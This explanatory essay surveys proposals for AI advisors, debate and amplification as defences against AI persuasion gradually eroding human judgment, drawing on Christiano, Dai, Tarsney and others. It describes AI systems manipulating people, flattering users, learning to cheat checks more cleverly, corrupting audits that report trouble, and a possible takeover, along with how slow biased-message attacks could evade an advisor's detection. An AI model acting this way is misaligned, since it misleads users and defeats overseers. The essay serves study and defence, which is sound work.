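# AI Reasoning Tools as a Defence Against the Gradual Erosion of Human Judgment

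## How human reasoning could gradually lose its influence

AI reasoning tools help people think through a question by checking claims, setting out the arguments on each side, or warning them when a message is misleading. Some researchers propose these tools as a defence against a gradual failure in which people keep their votes, shares and offices, but their reasoning has less and less effect on what happens. These researchers think the cause would be AI that becomes very good at persuading people and at hitting measurable targets that stand in for what people want. Others doubt that more AI can protect against this, partly because the tools would be trained with the same methods as the systems they are supposed to guard against.

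The best-known statement of this fear is Paul Christiano's essay *What failure looks like* (2019). Christiano helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a chatbot on people's ratings of its answers, and founded the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that studies how to make AI do what its makers intend. Part II of the essay concerns AI systems that seek to expand their own influence, which could end in a sudden loss of control. The worry about human judgment comes from Part I, which describes a slower decline. Christiano presents the decline as a possible scenario and offers no data for it.

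### Why trial and error favours what people can measure

Suppose a campaigner wants Bob to vote for Alice. The campaigner can try many persuasion strategies and keep the ones that work, or build a good model of Bob's behaviour and search for whatever would get his vote. Both methods need a result that arrives soon and is easy to count, such as a vote. Now suppose a friend wants to help Bob work out whether he should vote for Alice, which depends on whether her winning would help create the kind of society he wants. The friend has no quick, countable measure of whether the help was any good. Christiano argues that trial and error cannot do the friend's job. The friend has to understand the question and why a given kind of help should lead to a good answer, and needs that understanding even to learn anything from new data.

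The essay gives several pairs of this sort:

| Easy to measure | Hard to measure |
|---|---|
| Persuading someone | Helping that person find out what is true |
| Making someone feel less uncertain | Adding to what that person knows |
| Raising reported life satisfaction | Helping someone live a good life |
| Lowering the number of reported crimes | Preventing crime |
| Increasing wealth on paper | Increasing real control over resources |

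Each entry on the left can serve as a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what people want. Proxy optimization means searching for whatever scores best on a proxy. As the search gets stronger, its results can move away from what people want.

Institutions already tend to favour goals that are easy to measure over goals that are hard to measure. Christiano argues that machine learning will widen the gap between the two, because it lets people try a huge number of strategies and search very large spaces of possible actions. Human reasoning then grows weaker compared with reasoning honed by trial and error, and easily measured goals increasingly determine society's direction.

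Christiano's claim is about the relative influence of human reasoning. At present, people thinking and talking about the future are almost the only force that deliberately steers it. He accepts that AI could benefit people enormously and make them better at steering the future, but he still expects their share of influence over it to shrink. Even if competition becomes no fiercer, organisations that pursue measurable goals tend to do better than those that pursue vague ones, so they come to control more resources, and AI increases their advantage.

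### How proxies come apart and repairs fail

People will try to harness the new optimization by building proxies for what they care about. At first this works. Companies that pursue profit deliver value to consumers, and police forces reduce complaints and make people feel safer. Later, in Christiano's account, manipulating consumers and capturing regulators become the easiest ways to make a profit, and hiding failures and suppressing complaints become the easiest ways to make people feel safe. Legislation designed to look responsive damages the public's ability to see its problems.

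One of the essay's examples bears directly on AI advice. Investors own shares in increasingly profitable companies and try to use the money to change the world. Eventually they have little real impact, because the expert advisors around them manipulate them into thinking they have had one.

At first, people notice such problems and respond by improving the proxies and restricting the worst practices. These repairs get harder as the system grows more complex. Suppose a city finds that complaints against its police have fallen because officers intimidate complainants, so it adds an independent survey. Some years later, nobody at city hall can follow how the police systems work or how they affect the survey, so the city buys an automated auditor. It chooses among auditors by a score, which means the repair now depends on its own trial and error and its own proxy. Christiano adds that the combined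 effect of millions of systems pursuing simple goals would eventually work against large attempts at reform.

Some of this dependence may come soon. In October 2026, Christiano told reporters that large parts of AI development would soon be extremely hard for people to follow, so they would have to rely on AI to measure and review other AI (BetaKit, *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI's "dangerous moment"*, 2026).

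The decline may never reach a point where everyone agrees that something has gone wrong. Many people would vaguely sense a problem, and there might be populist pushes for reform, but most would target the wrong things. States that sharply slowed AI would fall behind economically and militarily. Educated people would disagree in good faith, because people would be getting richer for a time and the forces taking control away from them would look much like corporate lobbying or self-serving officials. Tools meant to defend against this decline would come too late if people waited for an obvious crisis before using them.

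### Could people notice and replace the bad systems?

About two years after the essay appeared, Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, raised several doubts in *Some thoughts on risks from narrow non-agentic AI*. Ngo argued that new technologies usually do more good than harm, and that people tend to stop uses that are bad for humanity. A slow catastrophe would do unprecedented harm, so it should prompt unprecedented support for stopping it. Ngo also doubted that crude measures win in the long run, because a firm that optimizes for revenue growth is more likely to go bankrupt than one that optimizes for sustainable growth.

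In reply to the point about firms, Christiano said that long-run profit and survival are themselves easy to measure, and that companies make good use of the link between these goals and their short-term figures. But a firm's survival is different from serving its customers.

The main objection became more specific in the discussion beneath Ngo's post, where the question was why people could not keep working on the problem and replace the deployed systems with better ones. Christiano replied that they could keep working and still fail, because the problem might be very hard or the effort might be large but badly spent. Above all, there might be little time, because serious investment might come only five to ten years before a period of explosive technological growth. When people tried to replace the systems, they might find that they could not, or everything might look fine to them because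 they had lost the ability to perceive what was going on. He conceded that the slow decline might end abruptly, unless people were too disorganised to resist.

Much of this reply depends on change being fast. Christiano acknowledged that the story would sound very different to someone who did not already expect a massive acceleration in growth. If people had several decades to notice and correct each failure, Ngo's expectation would look more natural. Christiano also said at the time that he thought techniques for training AI towards hard-to-measure goals would most likely succeed, and that the essay was about what happens if they do not. He has since grown more worried, and his emphasis has moved to sudden takeover. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, puts the odds of an AI takeover at roughly even if developers build AI as fast and as easily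 as they can.

### Persuasion, manipulation and considered judgment

A tool that protects people from manipulation needs a definition of manipulation. Persuasion is changing someone's beliefs or choices through communication, by fair or unfair means. Manipulation is persuasion that works by misleading people or exploiting their weaknesses, and that they would not endorse if they understood it. Considered judgment is what a person would conclude given good information, time and careful thought. A person's reflective interests are the interests that this judgment would endorse.

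Philosophers do not agree on what counts as manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) groups most theories by whether they treat manipulation as influence that bypasses reason, as trickery, or as pressure. Each kind of theory has trouble with familiar cases. For example, a theory that requires hidden influence excludes nagging and guilt trips, which are usually quite open. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also notes that harmful manipulation is hard to distinguish from legitimate influence.

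Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind study, define manipulation by its process: it gets around a person's capacity to reason, or degrades it. On their view this is a harm in itself, whatever the person ends up believing. The philosopher Christian Tarsney (2024), in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, looks at the result instead. He compares what people believe or do after a message with what they would endorse under "semi-ideal" conditions. A person is in such conditions when she has had two things:

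- all the relevant information available to humanity, for instance on the public internet;
- enough time to deliberate, given how hard the question is.

Tarsney calls a statement manipulative if it tends to move a person's choice further from the one she would endorse under semi-ideal conditions, and deceptive if it does the same to her beliefs. For a yes-or-no question, let *p* be the probability Bob gives a claim before the message, *p′* the probability he gives it afterwards, and *q* the probability he would endorse under semi-ideal conditions. The message is deceptive if it tends to make |*p′* − *q*| larger than |*p* − *q*|. Suppose Bob thinks it 40% likely that Alice would bring rents down, and would say 60% after looking into it properly. A message that takes him to 30% deceives him, and so does one that takes him to 90%, because he is then 30 points away from 60% instead of 20. A message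 that takes him to 70% overshoots but leaves him closer to 60% than he was before.

Tarsney defines it this way for three reasons. The definition avoids the question of whether an AI has beliefs or intentions, which is unsettled and somewhat irrelevant to the person being misled. It also takes the user's own judgment as the standard, so a developer cannot excuse misleading people by saying that it was for their good. Finally, it stays close to something researchers could observe. Semi-ideal conditions require only that Bob have the material and the time, not that he reason well, so an experimenter could roughly create them. They are a workable approximation to considered judgment, but Tarsney estimates that testing even one model this way would take thousands of hours of human work.

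Berger (2026), in *Defining Strategic AI Deception Through Generalized Propositional Attitudes*, objects that definitions like Tarsney's leave out the deceiver's aims and so group simple, less dangerous cases with strategic ones. This objection matters more for finding out which AI systems are scheming than for designing a tool to protect Bob, who is worse off whether or not the deception is strategic.

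### A hard case: the true but one-sided message

Suppose Bob receives a message that gives five true facts in Alice's favour but leaves out another true fact that Bob would have thought important.

Under Tarsney's definition, the message has manipulated Bob if he would have turned against Alice after seeing everything, but not if he would still choose her. In the first case it is manipulative even though it contains no false sentence. Tarsney intends the definition to cover such cases, and gives the example of a news channel that constantly reports crimes by members of one group without ever saying that the group is unusually criminal.

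In *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?*, Breakey (2023) considers a persuader who believes her conclusion and gives only good reasons for it, but deliberately withholds a fact because it might lead the listener to the wrong answer. Breakey calls this manipulation even if the conclusion is correct, because the listener never agreed to let someone else choose his evidence. He makes an exception where the listener has compelling reason to expect a one-sided case, as with a salesperson or a politician. He also does not blame a speaker who left something out only because she ran out of time.

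So the two accounts can give opposite answers. Tarsney, but not Breakey, counts the message as manipulation if it comes openly from Alice's campaign and leads Bob astray. Only Breakey objects if it comes from Bob's own AI assistant, which he takes to be impartial, and leads him to the choice he would have made anyway.

A tool that follows Tarsney has to forecast what Bob would conclude on reflection, which is hard to do even for one person and one message. Looking for omissions and pressure tactics is easier, but the ones a tool flags may not be what cause the harm. In experiments with 10,101 people, Akbulut and colleagues found that how often a model used manipulative cues did not consistently predict how much it changed people's beliefs or behaviour. Such a tool also risks giving more false warnings about honest messages, which can push users away from good advice. If the goal is to protect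 considered judgment, Tarsney's standard seems to describe it better. Breakey's case shows what that standard misses, and this gap matters most when people trust the speaker as they would their own advisor.

### Three kinds of tool

A protective advisor is an AI that works for one user and helps them see through or avoid manipulation by others. The main reason to expect it to work is the parity argument, the claim that an AI as capable as the manipulator can recognize a manipulative message, because choosing such a message and recognizing it take similar skill.

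Debate and amplification are meant to help a person judge questions too hard for that person alone. In debate, two AIs argue for opposite answers and a less capable judge decides between them. Amplification splits a hard question into parts that a person can answer with AI help, then combines the answers.

Warnings and fact-checks add information to a message as someone reads it. Tarsney proposes "defensive systems" that would attach context to AI-generated statements in general. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) built an interface that identifies a chatbot's manipulative tactics during the conversation.

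### Two races

All of these tools must improve at least as fast as outside persuaders do: advertisers, campaigns, fraudsters and perhaps AI systems with aims of their own. The tools may start with an advantage. Tarsney argues that it is generally easier to lead people towards what they would believe on reflection than away from it, an asymmetry known as a truth advantage. He adds that the advantage is not absolute, and that a hostile AI might need to deceive people only once or twice.

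The tools must also do more than score well on the proxies that developers use to train them. Tarsney would prefer to train a defensive system by rewarding statements that move people to the views they would reach after sustained inquiry. He admits that this would take a lot of resources, and offers a less demanding alternative in which evaluators look into a statement themselves and then score the system's response for helpfulness. Asking users whether they liked the answer takes even fewer resources. Each of these simpler methods replaces considered judgment with something easier to measure, and Smith and colleagues note that training on people's preferences can inadvertently reward agreeable or sycophantic answers. Correcting the fault afterwards is also difficult, since penalties for cheating sometimes teach a model to cheat more cleverly, as Christiano warned in his 2026 lectures.

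Success in one race does not bring success in the other. An advisor that catches every fraud could still tell its users what they like to hear, and a perfectly loyal advisor could lose to a persuader with better information. Failures against outside persuaders are also easier to detect than flattery. A researcher can expose volunteers to a manipulative chatbot, give half of them the tool, and compare how far their beliefs move. Flattery is harder to detect because an advisor that has learned to please can produce the same contented users and good ratings as a good advisor. Christiano's investors were in this position. Part II of *What failure looks like* makes the same point about automated "immune systems", which come under the same pressures as what they are meant to suppress if machine learning plays a large role in building them.

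## The case that equally capable AI advisors can protect people

Christiano also made the main argument that a protective advisor could keep up with outside persuaders, in a 2021 discussion with Wei Dai, a cryptographer who has long written about how AI could damage human reasoning. They were discussing Christiano's *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021), a fictional account of a society that automates its economy and then its safety checks. People lose control when machines corrupt the cameras, audits and other instruments meant to report trouble. Dai noticed that persuasion plays almost no part in the story. The AI seemed loyal enough to keep hostile messages away from most people, and Dai asked how it could do so unless people retreated into an "info bubble" and cut off everyone outside.

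### How the defence would work

Christiano says he has no short answer, but describes several protections that would work together. The simplest is that people have limited attention. He expects the volume of communication to grow so much that people will ignore messages from strangers, and attackers usually cannot force anyone to read something. He compares this to physical safety, where people today mostly deal with objects and places that somebody is legally responsible for. He would want somebody to be responsible for messages too.

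AI advisors would read most messages before a person did and report their intended effect. Suppose a stranger writes to Bob about Alice's housing plan. Bob's advisor might tell him that the message is meant to make him angry with landlords and leaves out the city's cost estimate. Bob could then read it with that in mind, or skip it.

People who wanted to reach Bob would also have to put down a deposit or accept legal liability for whatever Bob would consider harmful on reflection. This makes manipulation costly even if the advisor notices it late or only occasionally. Loder, Van Alstyne and Wash proposed a similar scheme for junk email in *An Economic Response to Unsolicited Communication* (2006). Their "attention bond" is a sum, set by the recipient, that a sender must risk to deliver a first message. Their earlier paper, *Information Asymmetry and Thwarting Spam* (2004), shows that in some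 cases the bond leaves recipients better off than a free, perfect filter. Senders often know better than recipients whether a message is worth reading, and the bond gives them a reason to act on that knowledge.

For example, suppose a manipulative message is worth $2 to its sender, and advisors or later investigations catch 5% of such messages. With a $50 deposit, the sender's expected loss is $2.50, which is more than the message is worth. An honest sender who wrongly loses the deposit once in a thousand messages pays an average of 5 cents per message. Deposits would less effectively deter a sender who values a single success very highly, such as a foreign government trying to swing an election.

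Christiano thought filtering by automated readers would be only a minor part of the defence, alongside liability and reputation. Dai thought it was the most important part and pressed him on it. Liability and reputation do partly depend on filtering, because somebody has to recognize a message as manipulative before the sender can lose a deposit or their reputation.

### The parity argument

Suppose a campaigner's AI writes many messages, predicts how each would affect Bob, and sends the one most likely to win his vote. According to the parity argument, an equally capable advisor would see the problem with that message. Christiano's version rests on four premises:

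1. To manipulate Bob on purpose, the attacker has to predict that a particular message will probably change what he believes or does.
2. An advisor with the same ability and information can make the same prediction about the same message.
3. The advisor can also tell that the message would work for a reason Bob would not endorse.
4. An advisor that expects this can do something useful about it, such as withholding the message, explaining the trick or reporting the sender.

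If all four premises hold, the attacker gains nothing from cleverness alone, since Bob has the same cleverness on his side.

The prediction premise looks strongest when the attacker generates many messages and picks the most effective, the case Christiano considers clearest. The premise about Bob's reasons is harder to defend. An attacking AI trained on millions of votes may learn which messages succeed without learning whether they succeed through good arguments or trickery. The advisor has to distinguish the two, and no quick, countable result will teach it how. Christiano himself described this gap between persuading someone and helping them find out what is true in *What failure looks like*. An attacker and an advisor with the same general ability may therefore differ in how well they do their jobs.

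Christiano accepted that the argument becomes fuzzier when nobody can tell deliberation from manipulation. He also thought ideal deliberation is probably something people do together, so an advisor cannot protect Bob's judgment just by shielding him from other people's influence.

Developers might be able to give the advisor a head start. Davidson (2023) proposes in *Let's use AI to harden human defenses against AI manipulation* that developers train a "persuader" AI in a secure environment to convince people of statements already known to be true or false, using manipulation if that works best. An "analyser" AI would then describe the persuader's tricks in terms people can understand, and more limited "detector" AIs would learn to spot them. Developers would repeat this for each new generation of AI, and would release the detectors but never the persuaders. The detectors would then have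 been trained on tricks that other released systems had never practised.

Davidson does not expect the method to work for superintelligent AI, whose tricks people may be unable to understand. The method could also miss manipulation by omission, as when a chatbot undermines a group by never saying anything good about it. The one-sided message to Bob is similar. Human manipulators could also use the discovered tricks if they leaked before the defences were ready.

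### Why a well-informed advisor is hard to push

Christiano also gave a simple model of the advisor's task. Let *X* be the judgment Bob would reach through ideal deliberation. Nobody can run that process, so the advisor observes *X′*, what Bob concludes after ordinary thinking and conversation. It then forms *X″*, its best estimate of *X*, and acts on that. An attacker sends a message *M* to distort *X′*, hoping to distort *X″* as a result.

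If the advisor knows everything the attacker knows, the attacker cannot predict which way *M* will move *X″*. This follows from a basic property of rational estimates: someone who expects to hold a higher estimate tomorrow should raise it today. Let *K* be everything the advisor knows before *M* arrives, and let E stand for an expected value. Then:

E[*X″* | *K*, *M*] = E[*X* | *K*, *M*] = E[*X* | *K*]

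The left-hand equality holds because the advisor's estimate after seeing *X′* must, on average, equal its estimate beforehand. The right-hand equality holds because the attacker chose *M* using only information that the advisor already had, so the advisor learns nothing new about *X* from *M*. The last expression does not contain *M*, so the expected value of *X″* is the same whichever message the attacker picks.

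Suppose Bob would, on reflection, think it 60% likely that Alice would lower rents. The attacker and the advisor both predict that *M* adds 30 points to the probability a reader would otherwise have given. Bob reads it and arrives at 90%, so the advisor subtracts 30 and gets 60%. A cruder message might bring nearly everyone to 90%, regardless of what they would otherwise have thought. Bob's answer would then be almost useless as evidence about *X*, and the advisor would rely on its earlier estimate.

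The condition about knowledge is hard to meet. Suppose the campaigner has seen an unpublished survey showing that a plan like Alice's failed elsewhere, and sends Bob everything except the survey. The advisor can allow for omissions in general, but the campaigner knows that this omission is serious, so can predict which way the advisor will err.

Even when the condition holds, the result protects only *X″*, and Bob himself still believes 90%. His advisor may act well on his behalf, but his own judgment recovers only if the advisor can explain the correction and he accepts it. This is a large gap for anyone worried about human reasoning losing its influence.

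Christiano listed three complications of his own:

- Nobody has a definition of the ideal process that is supposed to produce *X*.
- An advisor that defers to Bob and lets him correct it is doing something quite different from treating his opinions as evidence about *X*.
- Other people's behaviour is also evidence about *X*, and the attacker may know things about those people that the advisor does not.

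### An attacker who picks the best of ten messages

Christiano imagined an attacker who thinks of a few things a person might naturally say and sends whichever pushes the reader furthest towards a chosen conclusion. Each message would be harmless in an ordinary conversation, but the attacker always chooses ones that push the same way, so small errors add up.

To estimate how quickly an advisor could notice, suppose the attacker writes 10 natural messages each time and sends the one with the strongest push. Suppose also that the push from each message is an independent draw from a normal distribution with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. An honest speaker in effect sends one of the 10 at random, so honest pushes average 0, while the attacker's average about 1.54 standard deviations.

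One such message proves little, since about one honest message in 16 pushes at least that hard. Over several messages, though, honest pushes tend to cancel out and the attacker's do not. Suppose the advisor averages the pushes it has seen and raises the alarm at a level that an honest speaker would exceed only 1% of the time:

| Messages seen | Average push that triggers the alarm | Approximate chance of catching the attacker |
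|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.33 | 10% |
| 2 | 1.64 | 38% |
| 3 | 1.34 | 71% |
| 4 | 1.16 | 90% |
| 5 | 1.04 | 98% |

Five messages are nearly always enough, but by then the attacker has pushed the reader by about 7.7 standard deviations in total, so the advisor also has some damage to undo.

A patient attacker can move the reader further by pushing less with each message. If it writes only two messages each time and sends the stronger, the average push falls to 0.56 standard deviations, and the advisor needs about 50 messages to be as reliable as it was with five. By then the reader has moved about 28 standard deviations. Dai had asked about this sort of attack, in which an AI talks to someone over a very long period while trying not to set off any alarms.

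A more basic weakness is that the advisor has to know that honest messages average zero. Honest discussion might drift towards the attacker's conclusion because that conclusion is right and people keep finding good arguments for it. If honest messages also averaged 1.54, the test would not work. The attacker's messages would still vary less than honest ones, with a standard deviation of about 0.59 instead of 1, but an attacker could hide this by varying its choices and accepting a somewhat smaller push.

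Christiano acknowledged that the advisor can tell which of two messages pushes harder but never sees the messages that the attacker rejected, so it cannot tell biased selection from a discussion that is rationally heading the same way. He thought this problem could arise only when the right conclusion depends on things that other people know and Bob and his advisor do not, or when Bob wants to defer to a process that involves other people. That would include much moral and political argument, where people expect to learn from one another, but exclude many frauds and false factual claims, which an advisor can often check for itself.

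### Philosophical errors that neither side can detect

Dai's main example was an attacker who wants Christiano to adopt some religion, ideology or moral theory and spread it to his friends. Dai asked what an advisor could say when it saw one of the attacker's messages. Christiano began with easier attacks. He said that if a message would lead the user to believe something false, the advisor should explain the error. If it contains a threat, the advisor should help the user follow his preferred policy for dealing with threats.

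The attack Dai had in mind looks like a normal conversation about philosophy but ends in a false conclusion. Neither the user nor the advisor can find the mistake, because nobody knows which kinds of philosophical reasoning reliably lead to the truth. An advisor as capable as the attacker does not help here, because the attacker only needs a convincing argument and can be just as ignorant as the advisor about whether the conclusion is true.

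Christiano replied that he had been thinking of people under attack as they went about their ordinary business. He did not expect them to settle deep moral questions during a short, dangerous period of rapid change. They could postpone those questions and meanwhile tell their AI not to treat untrusted material as evidence about what is good. This seems reasonable for a question like the meaning of life, but it works less well for Bob, who has to vote on a particular day and whose choice depends partly on what kind of society he thinks is good.

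Dai raised the same problem in response to Davidson's proposal, because developers have no list of philosophical statements known to be true or false to train a detector on. Lukas Finnveden, a researcher who works on AI risk, suggested finding habits of reasoning that work well on questions with clear feedback and then applying them to philosophy. He argued that human philosophical ability arose in much this way, since evolution selected people for practical success and they also became far better at philosophy than their chimp-like ancestors. Dai thought this could help, but also that philosophical reasoning might partly be a separate kind of thinking that practice on factual questions would not develop. This evolutionary history is good evidence that some skills transfer, but weaker evidence that resistance to manipulation would be one of them, especially if some tricks work only in philosophy.

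### Filters that freeze moral change

Dai then considered how a filter for such attacks might work. Christiano's advisor could keep a model of what Dai would naturally say and treat anything unusual as a sign that another AI had manipulated him. But people also change their minds for good reasons. If Dai wanted to discuss an unexpected moral view he had reached, his own AI might warn him that Christiano's AI would treat it as possible manipulation and might block him.

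People would then have a reason to keep surprising views to themselves. Moral progress would depend less on people's own thinking and more on which views the filters let through. An advisor trained on respectable opinion in 1750 might have treated a sudden conversion to abolitionism as a sign of manipulation. Dai feared that this failure could become permanent, because anyone who proposed improving the filters would appear to be trying to corrupt them.

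Christiano replied that he would rather have the advisor examine the effects of a message than guess whether the speaker is malicious or compromised, so an unusual opinion would not by itself count against anyone. But he agreed that against Dai's philosophical attack, his proposal would look a lot like the filter Dai had described. To judge the effects of a moral argument, an advisor needs some expectation of where honest moral discussion would lead, and an advisor with a poor expectation could block good arguments as well as bad ones.

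Christiano's plan required people to put off moral debate until the dangerous period was over. He worried most that they would keep arguing online and tell their AI not to protect them from manipulation. He worried less about whether communities could learn to trust one another again afterwards, but he did not think it would be easy. Two groups that had kept apart for years would each have reason to suspect that the other had become hostile. They could try sharing detailed records of their history, or moving into new communities whose origins everyone could check, though he called these remedies exotic. He also disliked the idea of trusting people only because they lacked the AI help they would need to attack.

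### The defender's exposed position

Christiano attached what he called a big caveat to the parity argument: the defender is in "the position of the interior", a phrase from writing about security. *Concentration of resources* (2004) quotes the security expert Bruce Schneier's explanation that a country has to guard against every kind of attack, while a terrorist needs only one weak spot. Bob's weak spot might be a subject he knows little about, a friend he trusts too much or a bad week. If 100 independent attempts each have a 2% chance of getting past his advisor, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 87%.

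TaoSecurity's *Defender's Dilemma vs Intruder's Dilemma* (2009) argues that defenders have an advantage too, because they need to detect only one sign of an intruder to begin responding. If a campaign to change Bob's ideology takes 20 messages, and his advisor has an independent 10% chance of catching each, the campaign has only about a 12% chance of escaping notice. Schneier (2017) still held that attack is easier than defence on the internet, but recommended an article by Rebecca Slayton, who points out that a cyberattack takes much more than finding and exploiting a weakness. The extra work reduces the attacker's advantage.

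An advisor therefore has many chances to catch a long campaign, if it can recognize the signs at all, but may have only one chance to catch a one-off fraud. Deposits and liability matter most for one-off frauds, because they can punish the sender afterwards.

Detection also has to lead to a response. In *Another (outer) alignment failure story*, AI watchdogs at first explain real dangers, and people act on the warnings. But a model trained to find alarming stories can always produce one, and people gradually lose the ability to tell serious warnings from bogus ones and eventually become numb to all of them. A protective advisor could fail in the same way, even if many of its warnings were correct, unless Bob could check them.

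### Matching the attacker's strategy

Christiano's broader reason for thinking that defenders can keep up is what he calls the strategy-stealing assumption. The name comes from game theory. In certain games where an extra move can never hurt, the second player cannot have a winning strategy. If there were one, the first player could make any opening move and then follow the same strategy, so both players would win, which is impossible.

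Christiano applies a looser version of this idea to the future. He assumes that for any strategy an AI with its own aims could use to gain long-run influence, a group of people with similar resources could use a comparable strategy to gain a similar amount of flexible influence. Flexible influence means money, knowledge, security and anything else useful for many different goals. For example, if people control 99% of resources and hostile AI controls 1%, people could divide into 99 equal groups, each doing as well as the AI, and expect to keep 99%.

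The parity argument applies similar reasoning to a single message. If an attacker has a method for finding persuasive messages, people with equally good AI can use the same method to find countermeasures. This requires AI that serves them, and Christiano considered a failure to build such AI the most obvious way the assumption could break down.

Dai objected that people might be unable to use a matching strategy even if one existed. Someone playing chess against a superhuman AI may realize that the opponent is taking the better positions, but can only respond by letting another AI choose every move. Christiano replied that Bob would not have to plan the strategy himself, because he could ask his AI to gather useful resources and keep him in control of them, then decide later how to use them.

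Persuasion does not fit this symmetry well. An attacker can gain influence by misleading Bob, but if the attacker is an AI pursuing its own goals, it has no human user for Bob's advisor to mislead in return. Christiano thought the strategy-stealing assumption was mostly true, but one reader who reviewed his argument found the exceptions he listed to be persuasive evidence that it was mostly false.

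### Keeping deliberation apart from competition

If the strategy-stealing assumption holds, people can safely put off their hardest questions, as Christiano's reply to Dai requires. He proposes to "decouple" deliberation from competition. Deliberation includes working out what one wants, learning about the world and settling disagreements, while competition includes making money, running political campaigns and fighting wars. The two are currently hard to separate because years of competing change people.

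Under Christiano's proposal, rivals would keep competing through AI systems that earn money, protect them and keep their options open. Meanwhile, the people could deliberate at their own pace and later tell the AI how to use what it had gained. They would lose little by deciding late if influence that can be put to different uses is about as easy to acquire as any other kind. Rivals could instead agree to stop competing until they had finished thinking, but they would have to halt even economic growth that might favour one side.

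Persuasion makes the separation difficult, because people deliberate largely by talking to each other, and every conversation is also a chance to mislead. Christiano did not think AI that faithfully does what its user intends would solve this. Groups could avoid manipulation by keeping apart, but then they would stop learning from each other. If they stayed in contact, each might rush to become smarter than the others, perhaps by handing decisions to AI that it did not fully trust. He expected the result to be messy and did not think complete separation would be possible.

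Dai also questioned whether people would deliberate well without competition. He argued that today's standards of reasoning, which came largely from the European Enlightenment, spread through conquest, or because other societies adopted them to avoid conquest and raise their living standards. Without such pressure, societies might slide back. Christiano partly agreed. He thought competition currently limits the influence of communities with badly flawed ways of thinking, and found the prospect of losing this check "scary", but on balance he still favoured the separation.

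### From principle to practice

Overall, Christiano thought that protecting people from AI manipulation did not seem especially hard in principle, but might still be too hard for civilization to manage. He compared it to cybersecurity, where some systems are much better protected than others. He expected the most easily manipulated people to lose their influence over the future for a time and often to regain it later, for instance through states that still cared about their welfare. If so, even a fairly successful defence would leave many people without a say while important decisions were being made.

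In *My response to AI 2027*, the Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin (2025) answers a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others in which superhuman AI arrives by 2027 and may wipe out humanity by 2030. He is more hopeful, and argues that anyone facing a superintelligent persuader should have a loyal AI of their own that is only slightly less intelligent and runs on their own device. As an early example, he gives Message Checker, a Taiwanese app that scans messages on the user's phone. He does not show how much weaker the advisor could safely be, but experiments with unequal pairs of AI systems can help establish this.

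Buterin concedes that getting everyone to use such tools quickly would be very difficult. If the important decisions all fell within one election cycle, he thinks it might be enough for politicians, civil servants and certain company employees to have them. He also accepts that defence becomes unrealistic if one developer gets very far ahead of everyone else.

Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, objected that in the scenario's catastrophic ending nobody learns in time how to make AI loyal to anyone. Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, added in the same discussion that the defensive tools would have to come from AI systems that were already working together against people, and that could fail to build the tools or build poor ones. Many competing developers might not help much if they all trained their AI with similar methods and data. Tom Davidson suggested also asking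 human experts for their best ideas, so that a good idea missing from the AI's list would arouse suspicion. Kokotajlo doubted that enough people would agree on what the omission meant.

These objections apply to the extreme case where all the leading AI systems are hostile, and they matter less if at least one capable system is loyal. But even a loyal system can't help people until somebody makes it into a tool they can use. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing advocate of caution about AI, raised this problem after some people had developed what he called AI-induced psychosis. He asked why nobody had already built an AI to talk them out of it. AI capable of doing so may have existed by then, but not as a tool those people could use.

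## The case that debate and amplification extend human judgment

A protective advisor can restore Bob's own judgment only if he can follow its explanation, and many public questions are too big for one person to follow. Judging a housing plan properly may take knowledge of building costs, flood maps and tax law that no single person has. Amplification and debate are ways of arranging AI help so that a person's judgment still decides the answer, even though they see only a small part of the work. Researchers at OpenAI proposed both in 2018, in papers Christiano co-wrote. In his talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, Sam Bowman, a safety researcher at Anthropic, describes the hope that whenever people rely on an AI's answer, it will trace back to something a human fully understood, with little deference to the AI.

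### How amplification works

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, want to train AI for tasks whose results nobody can quickly score, such as writing economic policy or designing a transit system, without falling back on a proxy. Amplification builds up a training signal from easier questions:

1. A person receives a question and splits it into smaller ones.
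2. Copies of the current AI answer the smaller questions.
3. The person combines their answers into an answer to the original question.
4. Developers train the AI to give that combined answer directly, without the splitting.
5. The person starts again with the improved AI and harder questions.

At first the AI answers at random, so the person can answer only questions that need no help. The AI learns to copy those answers. The person can then leave the simple parts of slightly harder questions to the AI, which then learns to answer the harder questions too. If all goes well, the final AI approximates what an enormous team of copies of that person would conclude. To save human time, a second model learns to imitate how the person splits questions and combines answers, then produces the examples used to train the AI.

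The key assumption is that a person working with several copies of the AI does better than one copy alone. The improvement can be small, since a team that does even 10% better gives the AI something to learn from. But errors can build up. If a combined answer depends on ten smaller answers, each with an independent 99% chance of being right, all ten will be right only about 90% of the time.

Combining answers also involves values. Suppose a city is comparing two transit designs. Copies of the AI can estimate the costs and forecast the delays, but somebody has to decide how much a faster commute for many people is worth if a few lose their bus. Christiano and his co-authors hope that the AI will learn such value judgments from the person who combines the answers, in which case it learns that particular person's values.

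Christiano and colleagues tested amplification on five toy problems, such as finding the shortest path through a network. The AI learned almost as fast as one trained on the correct answers. It needed tens of thousands of examples of how to split a problem, whereas ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers. However, a hand-written program did the splitting, so, as they acknowledge, the tests do not show whether people can split real questions well.

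### How debate works

In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei have the AIs compete instead of cooperating:

1. Two AIs see a question, and each states an answer.
2. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
3. A person reads the exchange and decides which AI gave the most true and useful information.
4. One AI's win is the other's loss, and developers train both to win.

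Suppose a traveller asks two AIs where to go on holiday. One says Alaska and the other says Bali. Bali sounds warmer, but the first AI points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time. The second replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The traveller does not have to think of the passport problem or compare every possible destination, because each AI has a reason to raise whatever would most hurt the other's case.

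Both AIs may give the same answer, so neither has to defend a falsehood. The method depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If so, honesty is the best strategy, because a capable opponent will expose a lie. Irving and his co-authors say that whether the claim holds in a given setting is an empirical question. They also suggest using the same model for both sides, because the AIs must be about equally strong.

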